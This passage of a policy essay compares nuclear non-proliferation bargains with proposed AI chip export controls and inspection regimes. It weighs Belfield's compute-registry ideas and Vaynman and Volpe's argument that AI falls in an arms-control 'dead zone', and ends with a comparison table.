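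Belfield would reply that chips are harder to get elsewhere than nuclear equipment is. Each item the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. He wrote that most assessments found little smuggling. That now looks optimistic, though nuclear controls also leaked and still slowed some programmes.

A concentrated chip supply gives little leverage if people need fewer chips. *AI Frontiers* warns that better methods could reduce the computing power needed for a given result, and that open models may soon be good enough for most business, criminal and military purposes. A country whose needs were met this way would have less reason to accept conditions to stockpile the best chips.

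Belfield concedes that his proposals would make much less sense if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, meant that capability no longer depended on huge data centres. He also argues that chips are hard to stockpile, because they go out of date so quickly that a country without new ones can't stay at the frontier. This is true of a country that wants to lead, but one that wants a single dangerous capability may accept falling behind if its existing chips are good enough.

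The threshold has the same problem. Belfield says that regulators intend to raise it over time so that it applies only to a few of the largest models. If some dangerous capability needs 10²⁶ operations today and half as many each year, a developer could reach it in two years with 2.5 × 10²⁵, well below the limit even if regulators left it unchanged. Raising the limit would spare small developers unnecessary rules but widen this gap. To keep that capability under control, regulators would have to lower the limit and inspect many more companies each year.

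Like the existing chip controls, the bargain is therefore better at slowing new capabilities than at containing old ones.

### Private developers and countries without a guarantor

A nuclear supplier usually bargains with a government that owns or tightly regulates the reactors. Frontier AI belongs mostly to companies, which can rent chips abroad, move staff and sell to customers in many countries. A government that signed an agreement would have to make those companies obey it.

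Belfield thinks the cost of training makes this manageable, because regulators would need to watch only five to ten of the world's largest companies. In 2024 he expected that a frontier training run in 2030 might need tens of millions of H100-equivalents and 5 gigawatts of power. Few companies can afford that, and a government could require developers to follow the rules before they acquire that many chips. But those companies are also among the country's largest investors and taxpayers. Several of the six that would report to Belfield's chip registry train their own frontier models, so auditors would have to check their reports carefully.

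The greater difficulty is that the bargain has the least influence over the countries that matter most, the United States and China. Neither has a security guarantor. The United States designs the leading chips itself, and China is trying to end its dependence on American suppliers. Even an agreement that worked perfectly in the Gulf, Europe and Southeast Asia would not cover most of the leading developers.

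The Non-Proliferation Treaty also let five states keep their nuclear weapons, but it was meant to stop others from getting the same weapons, whereas many of the risks of AI come from whoever reaches a capability first. Belfield himself thinks that an agency made up of American allies is more likely than one that also includes China. He acknowledges that countries such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia might resent a system that let others decide who gets chips.

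He denies that his agreement would treat China unfairly. The controls he was writing about cut China off from the best chips unconditionally, and his agreement would improve on that by offering a way to regain access in exchange for inspection. But China would have to believe that compliance would bring the chips, despite the American reversals over the H20. It would also have to accept inspectors while its main rival controlled the supply. Beijing can put some pressure on Washington with rare earths, so the two might one day negotiate arms control as equals, with each accepting limits in return for the other's. Neither would depend on the other for its defence.

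### Why inspectors might learn too much

Agreements between rivals depend on inspection. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe argue that how hard a technology is to inspect depends on how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and on how widely a country uses it in its armed forces and economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses look alike, and when the technology is widely used, they also see more that is unrelated to the agreement, including military and commercial secrets.

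A technology that combines both problems falls into what Vaynman and Volpe call the "dead zone", where any inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would reveal too much. They tested this on 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves and found that almost none of those in the dead zone was ever covered by an arms control agreement.

Anti-satellite weapons are their main example. From 1978 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban, but almost any spacecraft that can approach a satellite can also damage it. The Soviets wanted the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and Washington could not prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections could create "an unacceptable risk" by exposing sensitive information. The two countries did agree to limit long-range missiles, which are easy to recognise and have only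 a few uses.

Nuclear technology falls between these cases. Civilian and military plants look alike, so inspectors need a lot of access. But nuclear plants are separate from most of the economy and the armed forces, so governments could accept quite intrusive visits. When West German officials worried in 1967 that inspectors might spy for Moscow, they feared losing industrial secrets about nuclear technology, not exposing their country's wider defences.

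Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to fall in the dead zone. A military model may differ from a civilian one only in its code and weights, which few governments would show to a rival. Banks, factories and weapons will all use the same methods, so an inspector who understood one system might learn about many others. They suggest that governments agree on what people may do with AI instead of what they may possess. A ban on attacking power stations with AI doesn't require inspecting models, but governments could act on it only after the damage was done.

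Belfield's checks might avoid part of this problem. An auditor can count chips or test whether they are in use without reading a model's code, just as a nuclear inspector can weigh plutonium without learning how to design a warhead. Inspecting only the largest data centres would help too. Arms inspectors worked under a similar limit after the Korean War, when they could count incoming weapons only at agreed ports. These options make Vaynman and Volpe's forecast more convincing for military uses of AI than for very large training runs.

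Even a busy chip may be running a harmless task, and finding out requires a closer look. A later essay in AI Frontiers argues that the United States and China could give auditors comprehensive access to their leading AI companies. That might solve the problem of detection, but Vaynman and Volpe expect governments to refuse this kind of disclosure.

### Nuclear technology and AI compared

AI suppliers start from a stronger position than nuclear suppliers because there are fewer of them. But they have more trouble seeing what a customer does, and the customer needs them less once it has the chips. Suppliers in both fields struggle to assure customers that their terms will last, but American chip policy has changed especially fast. BIS gave the UAE better treatment in July 2026, then introduced a new licence requirement for advanced chips going there in November, as Holland & Knight note.

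| | Nuclear technology | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence | Many customers need foreign fuel and some also need protection, but each controlled item has 6 to 59 makers | Many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three companies, but the United States and China have no guarantor |
| Detection | Inspectors can measure material and visit specialised plants, though secret sites may escape them | Large data centres are easy to find, but it is hard to tell what their chips are calculating |
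| Substitutes | Other reactor sellers, home-made fuel and smuggled parts, but nothing replaces fissile material in a bomb | Smuggled or rented chips, Chinese chips, better methods and open-weight models a few months behind the best |
| Durability of supply | Reactors need new fuel every year or two, so a cut-off eventually stops them | Installed chips work for years, chipmaking tools decline without maintenance, and access to a hosted model can end at once |
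| Assurance | Agreements can last for decades, but Iran lost its promised benefits while complying | Most chip rules depend on the current administration, and China has been offered no stable way to regain access |
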